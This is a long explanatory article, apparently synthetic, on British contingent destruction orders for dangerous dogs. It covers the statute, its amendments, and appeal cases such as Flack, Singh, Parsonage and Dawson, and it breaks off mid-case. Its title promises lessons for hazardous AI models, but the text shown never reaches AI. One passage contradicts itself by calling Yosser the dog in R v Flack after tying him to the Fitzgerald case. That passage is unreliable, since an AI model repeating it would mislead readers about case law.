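# Contingent destruction orders for dangerous dogs, and what they suggest for hazardous AI models

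## What a contingent destruction order is

A contingent destruction order is a court order to kill a dog unless its keeper continues to meet stated conditions. The usual conditions are a muzzle and a lead in public places, neutering, and a home the dog cannot escape from. Courts in England, Wales and Scotland make these orders under the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, mostly after convicting someone of keeping a banned kind of dog or of letting a dog get dangerously out of control. In such cases the court can instead make an immediate destruction order, which has no conditions and can only be stopped by an appeal.

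Parliament added the contingent order to the Act in 1997. The original version had forced courts to order the destruction of some dogs they thought harmless.

### How killing became mandatory

Magistrates, who hear the less serious cases in England and Wales, can consider a complaint under section 2 of the *Dogs Act 1871* that a dog is dangerous and that its owner does not keep it under proper control. If they find the dog dangerous, they may order the owner to control it or order its destruction. An owner who disobeyed originally faced a fine of up to twenty shillings a day.

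This broad power is still in force in England and Wales. According to *Dogs Not Kept Under Proper Control*, a guide by the law firm Wheldon Law, the proceedings are civil and anyone can bring them. The dog need not have injured anyone, the incident may have happened on private land, and the danger may be to other animals as well as to people. The court cannot punish the owner but can make the owner pay the costs of the application.

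In 1991, after a series of attacks on people, Parliament passed a much stricter Act. Lord Houghton of Sowerby, its most persistent critic, later complained that the House of Commons had pushed it through every stage in a single day (*HL Deb 01 March 1995 vol 561 cc1557-76*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament).

Two offences in the Act matter here. The first, in section 1, is keeping a dog of a prohibited type, originally the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa. Ministers can add types, and have since added the Dogo Argentino, the Fila Brasileiro and the XL Bully. "Type" is wider than "breed", because the ban covers any dog with a substantial number of a prohibited type's physical characteristics, whatever its pedigree. Owners who already had such dogs could keep them if they registered them by 30 November 1991, had them neutered, took out insurance, and muzzled and leashed them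 in public.

Under section 3, the owner of any kind of dog, or whoever is in charge of it at the time, commits an offence if the dog is dangerously out of control. *Dangerous Dog Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, gives the main test as whether there are grounds for reasonable apprehension that the dog will injure someone, even if it does not. If the dog does injure a person or, since 2014, an assistance dog, the offence is aggravated and carries heavier penalties.

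Section 4, as Parliament first enacted it, provided that a court "may" order a dog's destruction after a conviction and "shall do so" after a section 1 offence or an aggravated offence, with no exception for dogs that posed no danger. Magistrates had been free since 1871 to choose between control and destruction, but in these cases they now had to order destruction.

Dempsey, a pit bull terrier from London, became the best-known dog in that position. In April 1992 a friend of her owner, Dianne Fanneran, was walking her on a lead and in a muzzle, as the law required. Dempsey seemed about to vomit, so the friend took the muzzle off. Two police officers saw her without it, and three months later magistrates in Ealing ordered her destruction. *Love Dempsey, hate pit-bulls* (1995), a leading article in The Independent, pointed out that the magistrates had no choice, although the muzzle had been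 off for only seconds. The article defended the ban, arguing that it had almost certainly saved lives, and asked only for some discretion in applying it.

Fanneran's appeals went on until 22 November 1995, when the High Court released Dempsey on a technicality. Fanneran, who had not been present when the muzzle came off, had not known that the original hearing was taking place. Animal People's *Court Calendar* (1995) reported the ruling as if the court had forgiven the missing muzzle. A campaigner who sat through the last hearing wrote in The Independent's *Victim of a dogmatic law* that destruction had looked inevitable almost to the end, and that a "tiny loophole" saved the dog. One of the judges, Mr Justice Rougier, said that the Act "bears all the hallmarks of an ill-thought-out piece of legislation", but his opinion could not change it, and the law would still have required the destruction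 of the next dog in Dempsey's position.

In December 1995, the Viscount of Falkland told the House of Lords that keeping seized dogs had cost £2.8 million in the Metropolitan Police area alone, and that he believed Dempsey's kennel bills had reached £60,000 (Hansard, *HL Deb 04 December 1995 vol 567 cc867-80*). He also said courts had become reluctant to convict because they knew the dog would then have to be destroyed. Meanwhile, the Home Office was encouraging prosecutors to use the 1871 Act wherever they could.

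### The 1997 amendment

A House of Lords committee under the judge Lord Templeman examined the problem and favoured discretion. In Hansard's *HL Deb 27 March 1996 vol 570 cc1816-26* (1996), Templeman gave the ordinary examples of a dog defending its owner against an attacker and a dog reacting when somebody foolishly takes its bone away. If the dog injured someone in a public place, the owner had committed an aggravated offence and the dog had to be destroyed, even if it clearly posed no danger to anyone else.

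The government objected that a mere risk of destruction might not deter every owner as well as the certainty of it. Owners of registered pit bulls kept their dogs muzzled partly because they knew that a lapse would mean the dog's destruction. Ministers also wanted the type to die out on schedule. Templeman replied that owners who flouted the rules would still expect to lose their dogs, since magistrates would spare a dog only where there was a very good excuse. He added that every registered dog was neutered, so sparing one or two would not prolong the type's existence in Britain. The number of registered dogs had already fallen from 8,600 to 3,600 by the end of 1994.

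The following year, Parliament passed a compromise. Falkland's bill would have given the courts complete discretion. The version that came back from the Commons, which Falkland explained in Hansard's *HL Deb 20 March 1997 vol 579 cc1139-43* (1997), kept a presumption in favour of destruction and let courts depart from it only where it was safe to do so. It also reopened the register of exempted dogs, closed since 1991. If the register had stayed closed, the courts' new discretion would have achieved little for prohibited types, because nobody could lawfully have kept a dog that a court spared.

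The *Dangerous Dogs (Amendment) Act 1997* came into force on 8 June 1997. It also applied to dogs already under a mandatory destruction order. If the dog was still alive, the order lapsed and the case went back to the court for a fresh decision.

### Two kinds of contingent order

The amended Act has one kind of contingent order for dogs of a prohibited type and another for dogs that someone has failed to control.

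A contingent destruction order for a dog of a prohibited type requires the dog to be destroyed unless it is exempted from the ban within two months. Under section 4A(1), a court that convicts someone of keeping such a dog, and decides against immediate destruction, must make this order. The keeper then has to obtain a certificate of exemption, which lets a named person keep the dog under lifelong conditions. In 1997, the keeper had to have the dog neutered, tattooed and microchipped, insure against it injuring other people, and pay a fee. The court can extend the two months if the paperwork or surgery takes longer.

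The conditions come from the national exemption scheme, not the court, and are much the same for a placid dog as for a difficult one. *Practice and Procedure* (2012), from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), records that in the 2012 Sandhu case, which concerned two pit bull terriers, the High Court held that a judge making this kind of order had no power to add conditions. The order need not imply much about the individual dog. In *Stronge, R (On the Application Of) v The Commissioner of Police* (The National Archives), both sides agreed that a pit bull type called Bleu had an excellent temperament and had never, as far as anyone knew, shown aggression. Magistrates still made a contingent order for him in January 2017, because that was the only lawful way to keep him alive. The scheme was small until the XL Bully ban brought tens of thousands of dogs into it.

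Under section 4A(4), a court can order that a dog that has been dangerously out of control be destroyed unless its owner keeps it under proper control. The order can apply to a dog of any breed. The court may specify how the dog must be controlled, whether by muzzling, a lead, exclusion from particular places "or otherwise", and it can require neutering if the dog is male and neutering would make it less dangerous. The Act sets no deadline or end date, so the owner's duty is ongoing.

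Section 4A(1) is untidily drafted. It refers to aggravated offences as well as to banned dogs. Read literally, it means that a court which spares a Labrador after a bite must order the dog to be destroyed unless it is exempted from a ban that never applied to it. The Court of Appeal's judgment in Kelleher (2012) points to the workable answer, which is that section 4A(4) covers both aggravated and non-aggravated offences.

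### The public safety test

In the mandatory cases, a dog can be considered for a contingent order only if it passes the public safety test. Under section 4(1A), a court does not have to order destruction if it is satisfied that the dog "would not constitute a danger to public safety". The court must be satisfied that the dog is safe, so a lack of proof that it is dangerous is not enough.

The defendant therefore bears the burden of proof after an aggravated offence. The Crown Prosecution Service quotes Kelleher as saying that for other section 3 offences it is "the other way around", so the court will not order destruction unless the evidence persuades it that destruction is necessary. The standard is the civil one, more likely than not. If the evidence about a dog's temper is evenly balanced, the court must order its destruction if it has bitten someone, because its keeper has failed to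 prove it safe, but has no sufficient reason to do so if the dog only chased and frightened someone.

If the prosecution alleges that a dog is of a banned type, the law presumes that it is unless the defendant shows otherwise. A defendant who cannot show this must still satisfy the court that the dog is safe.

Until 2014 the Act did not list what a court should consider. Parliament then added section 4(1B), which requires the court to consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether its owner, or the person in charge of it for the time being, is a fit and proper person. The court may also consider any other relevant circumstances. The dispute in the Dawson case is whether those circumstances include the muzzle and lead that an order would impose.

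The second compulsory factor means that a dog can fail the test because of its keeper. *30 years of the dangerous dogs act time for change*, by lawyers at the barristers' chambers 1MCB, concludes that a dog that is not otherwise dangerous can become so in law if its owner is unfit. Templeman expected this in 1996, when he spoke of magistrates condemning a dog "not because it has done wrong but because the court cannot trust the owner". This may seem hard on the dog, but a contingent order protects nobody if the person responsible will not follow it, since every condition is something that person has to do day after day, usually with no official watching.

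Courts have some guidance on who is fit to be in charge of a dog. The Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order*, a summary for judges and magistrates, mentions relevant convictions, cautions and penalty notices, the suitability of the premises, and earlier breaches of court orders. If the police returned the dog while the case was pending, the court can also consider whether the person kept to the conditions of its release. This is probably the most informative factor, since the court is being asked to let the person keep the dog under conditions again.

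### Cases without a conviction

Section 4 applies only after a conviction, but sometimes no one is convicted. The police may seize a stray pit bull and be unable to find an owner, or a prosecution may collapse even though the dog is still illegal to keep. Under the 1991 Act, the police had been unable either to release or to destroy some of these dogs.

The 1997 amendment also added section 4B, which lets a magistrate deal with the dog directly. It applies if nobody has been or will be prosecuted over the dog, or if the police cannot return it without putting its owner in breach of the ban. In the second case, the magistrate must order a prohibited dog's destruction unless satisfied that it is safe, applying the same public safety test and, since 2014, the same list of factors. A magistrate who spares the dog must make the two-month order under section 4B(3). The owner can therefore keep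 the dog lawfully without getting a criminal record.

Section 4B has no counterpart to the "proper control" order. If an ordinary dog has frightened people and the police do not want to prosecute, the way to impose conditions in England and Wales is still a complaint under the 1871 Act.

### Delay while an appeal is pending

Under section 4(3), no one may kill the dog until the time for giving notice of appeal has run out and, if someone does appeal, until the appeal is decided or withdrawn. The wait can end early only if the offender (and the owner, if that is a different person) tells the court that there will be no appeal. This protection applies to both kinds of contingent order.

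Under the original 1991 law, a person facing a mandatory destruction order could appeal against the conviction but not the order, so they could not accept guilt and contest only the dog's destruction. The 1997 amendment removed that restriction.

The delay keeps the dog in kennels and may cost the offender money. In *Carolyn Barnes and Belfast City Council* (2011), Belfast County Court heard an appeal over a pit bull type that had already been in the council's custody for seventeen months, about a quarter of its life. The case also shows how Northern Ireland lagged behind. The 1997 Act did not extend there, and a court that found a dog to be a pit bull type had to order its destruction until a 2011 amendment introduced the public safety test and the two-month contingent order. Even then, the judge noted, Northern Irish councils had no means of issuing exemption certificates.

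### The range of measures

A contingent destruction order is one of several ways to deal with a worrying dog. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Who imposes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or behaviour contract | Police or council | The owner hears what has to change, or signs a promise to change it. |
| Dog control notice (Scotland) | Council officer | The owner must take set steps, such as using a lead or attending training. |
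| Control order under the 1871 Act (England and Wales) | Magistrates, in a civil case | The owner must keep the dog under proper control, with or without listed measures. |
| Contingent destruction order | Criminal court, or a magistrate under section 4B | The dog dies unless the keeper meets the conditions. |
| Disqualification of the keeper | Criminal court | The offender may not have custody of any dog for a period the court chooses. |
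| Immediate destruction order | Criminal court, or a magistrate under section 4B | The dog dies, subject only to appeal. |

The Scottish notice is a civil notice, and it is the closest equivalent to a contingent order that doesn't threaten the dog with death. The guidance in the Scottish Government's *Control of Dogs (Scotland) Act 2010* describes the approach as "deed" not "breed", because it responds to what a dog has done and aims mainly at the owner's behaviour. The notice can impose many of the same terms as a section 4A(4) order, including a muzzle, a lead, neutering for males and exclusion from places, and it can also require the owner and dog to attend a training course. In England, some police forces have been able since January 2024 to issue fixed penalty notices, which leave no criminal record, for section 3 offences.

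Disqualification is hard to classify because it applies to the person rather than the dog. The dog may live, but someone else has to take it on, which is difficult for a prohibited type. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that a court should not use a contingent order to rehome such a dog with someone who has had no previous contact with it. A disqualified owner can ask the court to lift the ban after a year.

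The Act does not require a court to work its way up this list. The closest thing to such a rule is in R v Flack (2008), where the Court of Appeal said that a court should ordinarily consider a contingent order before an immediate one.

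## R v Flack: considering conditions before killing

R v Flack reached the Court of Appeal in 2008, after a conviction under section 3(1) for letting a dog get dangerously out of control in a public place. Lawyers cite it for six principles that Mr Justice Silber, who gave the judgment, drew from the Act. Later judges often quote all six, as the Court of Appeal did in *R v Hill* (2010). In plain words, they are:

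1. After a section 3(1) conviction, the court has the power to order the dog's destruction.
2. It need not do so if the dog passes the public safety test.
3. Before ordering immediate destruction, it should ordinarily consider a contingent order.
4. A contingent order can set conditions on how the owner controls the dog.
5. If the court is satisfied that such a condition would stop the dog from being a danger, it should not order destruction.
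6. The court must look at all the relevant circumstances, including the dog's history of aggression and the owner's history of controlling it.

Most of these principles restate the Act, but the third goes further. The Act says only that a court "may" make a contingent order, whereas Silber said a court should normally consider one before ordering immediate destruction. The fifth principle, on what a court should do if conditions would be enough, assumes that the court can take a muzzle into account when judging danger. The Dawson case later made that doubtful.

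Flack was about poor control rather than a banned type. Steve Forster, a law lecturer, notes in an article on the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* that the Court of Appeal soon extended the Flack criteria to a pit bull type, in R v Baballa in 2010.

### Four appeals

Trial judges did not always follow the third principle. In R v Davies, nobody told the judge about it. Grant Davies was out with an Alsatian and a Labrador, both off the lead, when they ran towards a neighbour walking her dog. At least one of them attacked it. The neighbour tried to defend her dog, and a deep bite to the finger left her with a permanent disability. *Dangerous Dogs and Destruction Orders* (Crosby, 2010) records no earlier attack by either the Alsatian or the Labrador. But Davies was not contrite. He gave evidence that his dogs had only been playing and that the neighbour's own dog had bitten her.

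The recorder (a part-time judge) decided that the Alsatian was responsible and ordered its immediate destruction. She considered only whether the dog was a danger to the public, and thought it clearly was. Davies's lawyer accepted this and made no further argument. The Court of Appeal overturned her order because she had not considered a contingent destruction order. It spared the Alsatian on condition that Davies kept it under proper control, on a lead and muzzled in public.

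In *R v Harry* (2010), the problem before the Court of Appeal was the lack of a report on the dogs. Jamie Harry let two dogs, a bull terrier called Snoop and a Staffordshire cross called Millie, into his parents' garden in Wrexham without checking the side gate, which a builder had left open. The dogs got out and ran up to a man in the street, seeming friendly at first, but then Snoop bit him on the penis, legs, stomach and back. Both dogs chased him from house to house, still biting, until someone let him in. Most of the wounds were superficial, and he was off work for two weeks. Neither dog had done anything like it before, and the recorder accepted that Harry and his parents were conscientious owners. The recorder still ordered the destruction of both dogs because the attack had been sustained and unprovoked, and he refused to adjourn the case for the defence to get a report on them.

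The Court of Appeal said the judge should have allowed the adjournment. After reading a vet's report, it decided that the attack did create a future risk, but that a contingent order could deal with it. The new order required the owner to keep both dogs under proper control and restraint, and to have Snoop neutered within 56 days. It did not mention a muzzle.

Albert Hill also had a good record, but his appeal did not save his dog. Hill, who was 74 by the time of the hearing, was walking a ten-month-old Staffordshire bull terrier in St Albans when it seriously bit an off-duty police officer jogging past. It then broke free and jumped at the constable who came to investigate, marking his shin, and finally seized a passer-by's trousers. All three incidents happened within an hour. Hill had a muzzle with him but did not put it on the dog, even after the first bite. He had had no earlier trouble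 with the dog, and nobody doubted his remorse.

The Court of Appeal said the sentencing judge was wrong not to consider a contingent destruction order. It had adjourned an earlier hearing in the hope that Hill would return with evidence of safe arrangements. His barrister could say only that the dog now stayed within the grounds of Hill's home and that other people would walk it if necessary, since Hill could not physically control it. The barrister could not describe the fence or name these people. The judges left the immediate destruction order in place "with great regret".

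The court spared Davies's Alsatian but not Hill's dog because it could set conditions for the Alsatian that Davies was able to carry out. A muzzle and lead would have made little sense for Hill's dog, because Hill could not hold it and no one else had been named to do so. The number of bites also counted against Hill's dog, but the severity of the injuries does not explain the different outcomes, since Davies's neighbour suffered permanent damage.

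In the Court of Appeal case *R v Singh* (2013), the judge had a full set of conditions in front of him. Navdeep Singh volunteered at a Sikh centre in Southall and kept his German Shepherd, Ace, in its fenced garden. One evening Ace ran out and attacked a twelve-year-old boy, who needed surgery and eight stitches for a deep thigh wound. Seven weeks later the boy still had nightmares and difficulty walking. Ace had no history of attacks. Singh had no convictions and good references, but he insisted that the boy must have untied the dog, which the jury did not believe.

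An animal psychologist, Roger Mugford, examined Ace and proposed three conditions: a lead of no more than two metres held by a responsible adult, a muzzle in public, and castration. The judge ordered Ace's destruction anyway and disqualified Singh from keeping dogs for four years. The Court of Appeal reversed both decisions. The judge had not explained why Mugford's conditions would fail, and he had not weighed the evidence that Singh was generally a careful owner who had probably left a gate open in a careless moment. Ace had spent nineteen months in kennels by the time the court made a contingent destruction order with Mugford's conditions.

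### Reasons for rejecting conditions

Singh is now the authority for a duty to give reasons. In *Robert Fitzgerald v CPS* (2024), the High Court said that a court rejecting proposed conditions must explain why they would not deal with the danger.

The dog in R v Flack, Yosser, bit a woman's arm in the street, bruising it without breaking the skin, while he was under a contingent order for attacking another dog. His owner was seriously ill. The owner's brother, Terry Fitzgerald, offered to take Yosser on, and an expert, Helen Howell, concluded that Yosser would not be a danger if Fitzgerald became his owner and walked him muzzled and on a lead. The prosecution said in writing that it did not dispute her report. The Crown Court still ordered Yosser's destruction, saying that it had given the report "due weight" but could not be satisfied that he was safe.

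Lord Justice Coulson found this inadequate. The Crown Court's only criticism of Howell was that she had not seen Yosser out in public, which she could not have done because the police were holding him. If the point mattered, someone should have put it to her. A court can reject unchallenged expert evidence, for instance because the expert made an obvious mistake or relied on the wrong facts, but it has to have a reason. The High Court transferred Yosser to the brother, kept the lead and muzzle, and barred the original owner from handling him in public.

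A judge who has really asked whether conditions would be enough has done what Flack requires, even without citing Flack or any other authority. In R (Killeen) v Birmingham Crown Court (2018), the owner argued that an immediate order was unlawful because the court had not referred to the statutory criteria or the relevant cases. Forster quotes the High Court's answer that "the question is one of substance not form".

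Courts should also explain a decision to spare a dog. The Sentencing Council's *Contingent Destruction Order* is a script for announcing such an order for a dog of a prohibited type. It has a blank for the court's reasons for thinking the dog safe, and suggests mentioning the harm done, any earlier incidents or warnings, and whether the owner is fit to own that particular dog.

### Parsonage: the keeper has to bring the evidence

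Lord Justice Coulson also gave the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v David Allen Parsonage* (2025), which shows that the duty to consider conditions is little help to a keeper who has not prepared a case.

Parsonage owned Rocco, a Rottweiler-Labrador cross. In 2017 Rocco bit a woman's leg, and she needed stitches. Parsonage accepted a caution and signed a behaviour contract promising to keep Rocco on a lead in public for the rest of the dog's life. In 2019 Rocco bit another dog and threw it in the air, and Parsonage reportedly promised to muzzle him. In 2021 Rocco was off the lead again on the playing fields where the first attack had happened. When a woman stepped between him and her smaller dog, he clamped his jaws on her leg and shook his head.

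Parsonage first suggested that the victim's own dog might have bitten her. He later told a probation officer that he still did not muzzle Rocco and that the dog was "friendly to everyone". The judge found him untruthful and unfit to keep a dog, disqualified him for five years and ordered Rocco's immediate destruction. On appeal, his barrister argued that under Flack the judge should have looked into alternatives, such as rehoming Rocco with Parsonage's sister.

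The Court of Appeal disagreed. A judge does not have to investigate alternatives that the defendant has neither proposed nor supported with evidence. The sentencing judge had raised the possibility of a contingent order five months before sentencing, but Parsonage did nothing about it because he was determined to keep Rocco himself. He had no barrister at the sentencing hearing because he had dismissed his own less than an hour before it began. The court thought a barrister would have changed nothing, since there was still no evidence to present.

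At the appeal, Parsonage offered new evidence. His sister said Rocco had been living with her for months without showing aggression towards people, and a civilian dog legislation officer had visited and judged her a fit and proper person. The court refused to admit this evidence because Parsonage could have produced it earlier, and added that it would not have saved Rocco anyway. The sister had called the 2021 attack a "tragic accident", which suggested to the judges that she understood the danger no better than her brother did. Parsonage still went on walks with her and the dog, and had made no clear offer to give up ownership or accept particular conditions.

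Coulson warned that owners were increasingly opposing destruction outright at sentencing and then asking for a contingent order on appeal. He said the court would not tolerate this in future. Anyone who wants a contingent order must ask for it at sentencing.

The same judge saved Yosser on a brother's offer and refused to save Rocco on a sister's, but the offers differed. Terry Fitzgerald's offer for Yosser was unequivocal and came with an expert report that the prosecution accepted. It was also in time, because an appeal from magistrates to the Crown Court is a full rehearing, which gave Yosser's owner a second chance to produce evidence. Parsonage, whom the Crown Court had sentenced, had no such chance.

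Together, the two rulings require the keeper, who bears the burden of proof after an aggravated offence, to propose conditions and show that they would probably be enough. The court must then consider the proposal and explain any refusal. In Killeen, Lord Justice Hickinbottom had already described proposing conditions as one way of discharging the keeper's burden. After Parsonage, if there is no proposal and no evidence, the court has nothing further to consider.

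Parsonage is hard to reconcile with Davies, where the Court of Appeal substituted a contingent order even though the defence lawyer had not argued for one. The court in Parsonage did not overrule Davies, but a keeper today would be unwise to rely on Davies. In Hill, too, the judges treated the failure to consider a contingent order as an error although nobody had shown how one could work, whereas the same failure in Parsonage was not an error.

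The stricter approach is justified in practice because only the keeper knows who could take the dog, whether the fence is sound and what conditions the household would tolerate, so the judge has to rely on the keeper for this evidence. The drawback is that a dog's life can depend on how well its owner conducts a case. An owner without a lawyer may not know that a contingent order exists, or that it requires evidence. Parsonage was an easy case in this respect, because the judge had told his lawyer about the option months in advance. The same result would be harder to defend if nobody had told the owner.

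### What an expert can show

The usual evidence is a report by a vet or animal behaviourist who has examined the dog. Mugford saw Ace at his own premises, among unfamiliar people and dogs. He handled Ace, tested whether anyone could incite him to attack, fitted a muzzle and introduced another German Shepherd. Later, at Singh's home, he found a kennel with a run, a fence about two metres high, and several children who were evidently used to the dog. Howell examined Yosser and inspected the brother's house. She recommended repairing a broken fence panel there and using a child's safety gate to separate Yosser from visitors.

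Reports like these can change the outcome even after an appeal has failed. Kenton Hooker's dog Bruno had bitten a pedestrian and a cyclist six weeks apart. The LCCSA's *R (on the application of Kenton Hooker) v Ipswich Crown Court* (2013) says the High Court upheld an immediate destruction order because the Crown Court had properly considered a contingent one. Hooker then applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. The Commission sent the case back because of new reports from behaviourists. *A Suffolk dog owner has won a three year legal battle*, in the East Anglian Daily Times, reported that the Crown Court then spared Bruno on condition that he wore a muzzle and stayed on a non-extendable lead.

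No expert can promise that a dog will not bite again, and Howell wrote that no test could predict a dog's behaviour with certainty. Madeleine Forsyth, the vet in Harry, found both dogs friendly and obedient when she examined them with a police officer and someone from the kennels present. She thought that the attack came from the excitement of escaping together, and that the man's screaming and running may have encouraged the dogs to chase him. An examination cannot safely recreate that situation, so good behaviour in one is fairly weak evidence of what a dog would do if it escaped again. Her report was useful mainly because she explained what the owner had to prevent.

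A court can spare a dog despite this uncertainty, because the keeper only has to show that the dog is more likely than not to be safe. In Singh, the Court of Appeal accepted that some risk of another attack remained, but spared Ace because the conditions would reduce that risk.

The reliability of a report also depends on how much the expert knows about the dog's history. In Parsonage, the expert David Martin did not know what Rocco had done to the woman in 2021 or the full record of earlier incidents, which the judge gave as one reason for not relying on his opinion. A police dog legislation officer dismissed the 2017 behaviour contract as unnecessary without explaining why, although Rocco would not have bitten the woman if Parsonage had kept to it. The Court of Appeal found the officer's evidence not capable of belief and remarked that such officers are there to help protect the public,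 not dangerous dogs.

### A proposal for structured assessment

Hogue, Howell and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, argue that the usual way of assessing dogs for British courts is unreliable. (Howell appears to be the expert from Yosser's case.) Anyone can call themselves an expert on dog bites, since the courts require no registration and set no minimum standard. Many assessors use provocative tests, such as taking away a food bowl with an artificial hand, showing the dog a childlike doll or startling it with a noise. They may run these tests one after another, in a controlled setting quite unlike the dog's home, and each assessor decides what the reactions mean. An assessor who has recently read about a fatal attack may overrate the risk from a dog that looks like the one involved.

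Psychologists who assess violent offenders faced much the same criticism decades ago. They had relied on experience and intuition, which proved subjective and inconsistent. Some turned to actuarial tools, which use a formula to estimate a person's rate of reoffending from facts about them. These tools predict well, but they rely mostly on facts that cannot change, such as past offences, so they give little help in deciding how to reduce the risk. In response, psychologists developed structured professional judgement. The assessor works through a fixed list of factors supported by research, including changeable ones such as drug use, and then makes a reasoned judgement about the individual and how to manage the risk.

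Hogue and colleagues want a version for dogs. Its developers would first define the behaviour to predict, which Hogue and colleagues think should be a dog biting a person. They would then review the research, reduce it to an agreed list of risk factors covering the dog, its carers and its surroundings, and write a definition and guidance for each. One factor might be unmanaged health problems, since pain or the side effects of medicine can affect a dog's behaviour. The assessor would judge whether each factor applied fully, partly or not at all. They could assess a future home as well as the present one, which would suit cases like Yosser's, where the main question was how he would behave with a different owner. Assessors would need training and registration. Researchers would have to check whether different assessors reached the same view of the same dog, and whether the dogs they rated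 as risky went on to bite.

Nobody has built the tool yet, and there is less evidence to base it on than there is for human violence. Studies of dog bites are mostly retrospective, drawing on hospital records, vets' records or owners' surveys. Hogue and colleagues report only moderate and sometimes conflicting evidence even for familiar factors such as neutering, which the court ordered in both Harry and Singh. A structured list would at least make assessors consider the same factors and show their reasoning, which would make their reports easier to challenge. For human violence, though, structured judgement has generally predicted about as well as actuarial formulas.

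The proposal is also too narrow for courts because it measures only the likelihood of a bite. It leaves out severity because that depends partly on the dog's size, but a judge deciding whether a dog endangers the public can hardly treat a terrier's nip and a Rottweiler's mauling as equal. The definition would also exclude attacks on other dogs, although people get hurt trying to stop them, as Davies's neighbour did.

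## Dawson: whether a muzzle counts when a court judges danger

The Flack principles are based on the assumption that a court applying the public safety test can take a muzzle into account. Other judges have held that the court must assess the dog without any such conditions, and consider them only if the dog has already passed the test. Many dogs are safe on a lead and unsafe off it, so whether a dog is destroyed can depend on which reading the court adopts.

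In a 2024 case about a pit bull called Lightning, the Court of Appeal could have settled whether a muzzle counts when a court judges danger, but it decided the case without doing so.

### Lightning's escape

According to the Court of Appeal's *Dawson v Crown Court at Preston* (2024), police seized Kayleigh Dawson's dog, Lightning, in June 2019 as a suspected pit bull. In October a court found that he was not dangerous and made a contingent destruction order. He went home the following month. Dawson had to insure him, house him securely, and keep him muzzled and on a lead in public.

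On 7 February 2020 Lightning and Dawson's other pit bull, Storm, got out through an open gate. Lightning ran at a Staffordshire cross that a man was walking on a lead, seized it by the neck and pinned it down. When the man lifted his dog onto his shoulders, Lightning bit his hand, then caught the dog by its back legs and pulled it to the ground. The attack, in which Storm took no part, lasted about five minutes and ended only when a police officer used a disabling spray.

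The police seized Lightning, gave him back in May 2020 because of a mistake about the law, and seized him again that December. In the meantime Dawson had moved house and told the police but not the government department he had to notify. A failed direct debit had also left Lightning uninsured for six days. The dog had not attacked anyone else.

Nobody had been convicted, so the police applied under section 4B, and magistrates in Burnley ordered Lightning's destruction in May 2021. Dawson appealed to the Crown Court at Preston. The prosecution conceded that she was a fit and proper person, and the court accepted that the open gate was not her fault. The gate at her new home had deadbolts and a padlock. Lightning had shown no aggression to the police officer who assessed him or to Dawson's expert, Mr Barnett, who thought the dog was not a danger to the public.

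Dawson still lost. Barnett had suggested several reasons why Lightning might have attacked: fear of other dogs, frustration, poor social skills or rivalry with another male. None of these reassured the court, because whichever was the true cause might still be present next time. The court accepted that the conditions would greatly reduce the danger if Dawson followed them rigorously, but there had been "some slippage". When her barrister pointed out that the escape had been outside Dawson's control, the court replied that this was "really the worry".

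Dawson's challenge in the High Court failed in March 2023. In the Court of Appeal, her barrister Cathryn McGahey argued that the Crown Court should have given more weight to the muzzle, the lead and the new gate. To succeed, she had to show that such precautions count when a court judges whether a dog is a danger.

### Judging the dog as it is

In Grant (2017), the deputy High Court judge Jonathan Swift read section 4B as two steps in a fixed order. The court first decides whether the dog is a danger. It reaches the contingent order only if it finds that the dog is not a danger, and it must then make one. A court therefore cannot choose a contingent order simply because it thinks the conditions would protect the public well enough.

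The dog in Grant was a pit bull type that had escaped. The magistrates accepted evidence that he was pleasant and not aggressive, but ordered his destruction because they had doubts about his keeper. She was willing to control him, but she had two very young children, and the High Court's *Webb v. Avon and Somerset Constabulary & Anor* (2017) explains that the magistrates were entitled to think she might sometimes be unable to. Swift called the test "precautionary" and said that failing it need not reflect on the keeper's character.

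Swift said that Flack did not apply to section 4B, because Flack concerned orders made after a conviction and section 4B is for cases without one. He did not say that Flack was wrongly decided.

Another deputy judge followed Grant in the High Court's *Dodsworth & Graham-Burrows v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2019), which concerned three pit bull types. He added that the exemption scheme is open to a dog only if a court "has determined that the dog is not a danger to public safety", so the court must find the dog safe before the scheme's conditions can apply. Dodsworth adds little weight to Grant, though, because the owners' barrister, who had argued and lost Grant, accepted at the hearing that Grant was right.

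Webb was about who could take over a dog, but it matters here because it narrowed "any other relevant circumstances", the only part of the test that could cover conditions. Sky, a pit bull type, lost her exemption after her owner left her in kennels and settled in Australia. Her insurance had lapsed, and she was not living at his address. Barbara McCann, who had been walking her, offered her a home. The Crown Court thought Sky safe and McCann suitable, but the High Court held that this was not enough. The Act requires courts to consider the owner or "the person for the time being in charge", and a court could not use the catch-all phrase to add someone else who was willing to take the dog. The High Court sent the case back for the Crown Court to decide whether McCann's dog-walking had put her in charge of Sky.

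The fullest statement of this view came in Golding, in July 2019. Maidstone Crown Court had upheld an order to destroy a pit bull, and McGahey, for the owner, argued that the court should have considered the neutering, muzzle and lead that an exemption would require. The High Court disagreed. *Stuart Jessop represents Kent Police in judicial review of Dangerous Dogs Destruction* (2019), a note from the police barrister's chambers, 6 Pump Court, quotes the main passage, in which the court said that the listed factors concern the dangerousness of the dog itself and that "the methods of control are conceptually distinct."

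The Golding judges admitted that this conflicted with Baballa, the 2010 case in which the Court of Appeal had applied the Flack principles to pit bulls. They did not follow it because the court in Baballa had not considered section 4B, and because the case came before 2014, when Parliament first told courts what to take into account.

### Lord Carloway and the chained dog

Three months before Golding, Scotland's highest criminal court, the High Court of Justiciary, took the same view in a case involving a conviction, *Moira Hunter against Procurator Fiscal, Kilmarnock* (2019). A woman was taking her young son to nursery with a six-month-old Labrador on a lead. Hunter called out from her garden that her own dog, a Bull Mastiff, was friendly. It then ran across the road and attacked the puppy. When the woman picked the puppy up, the Bull Mastiff bit her three times and broke her finger.

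Hunter had a previous conviction involving the same dog and had ignored a court order to keep it on a lead. Her own expert, Elaine Henley, reported that while she was observing the dog, it had to be stopped from attacking another dog. The sheriff, the Scottish trial judge, ordered that the dog be destroyed. The commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice in Scotland sent the case to the appeal court, partly because the sheriff had not considered a contingent order.

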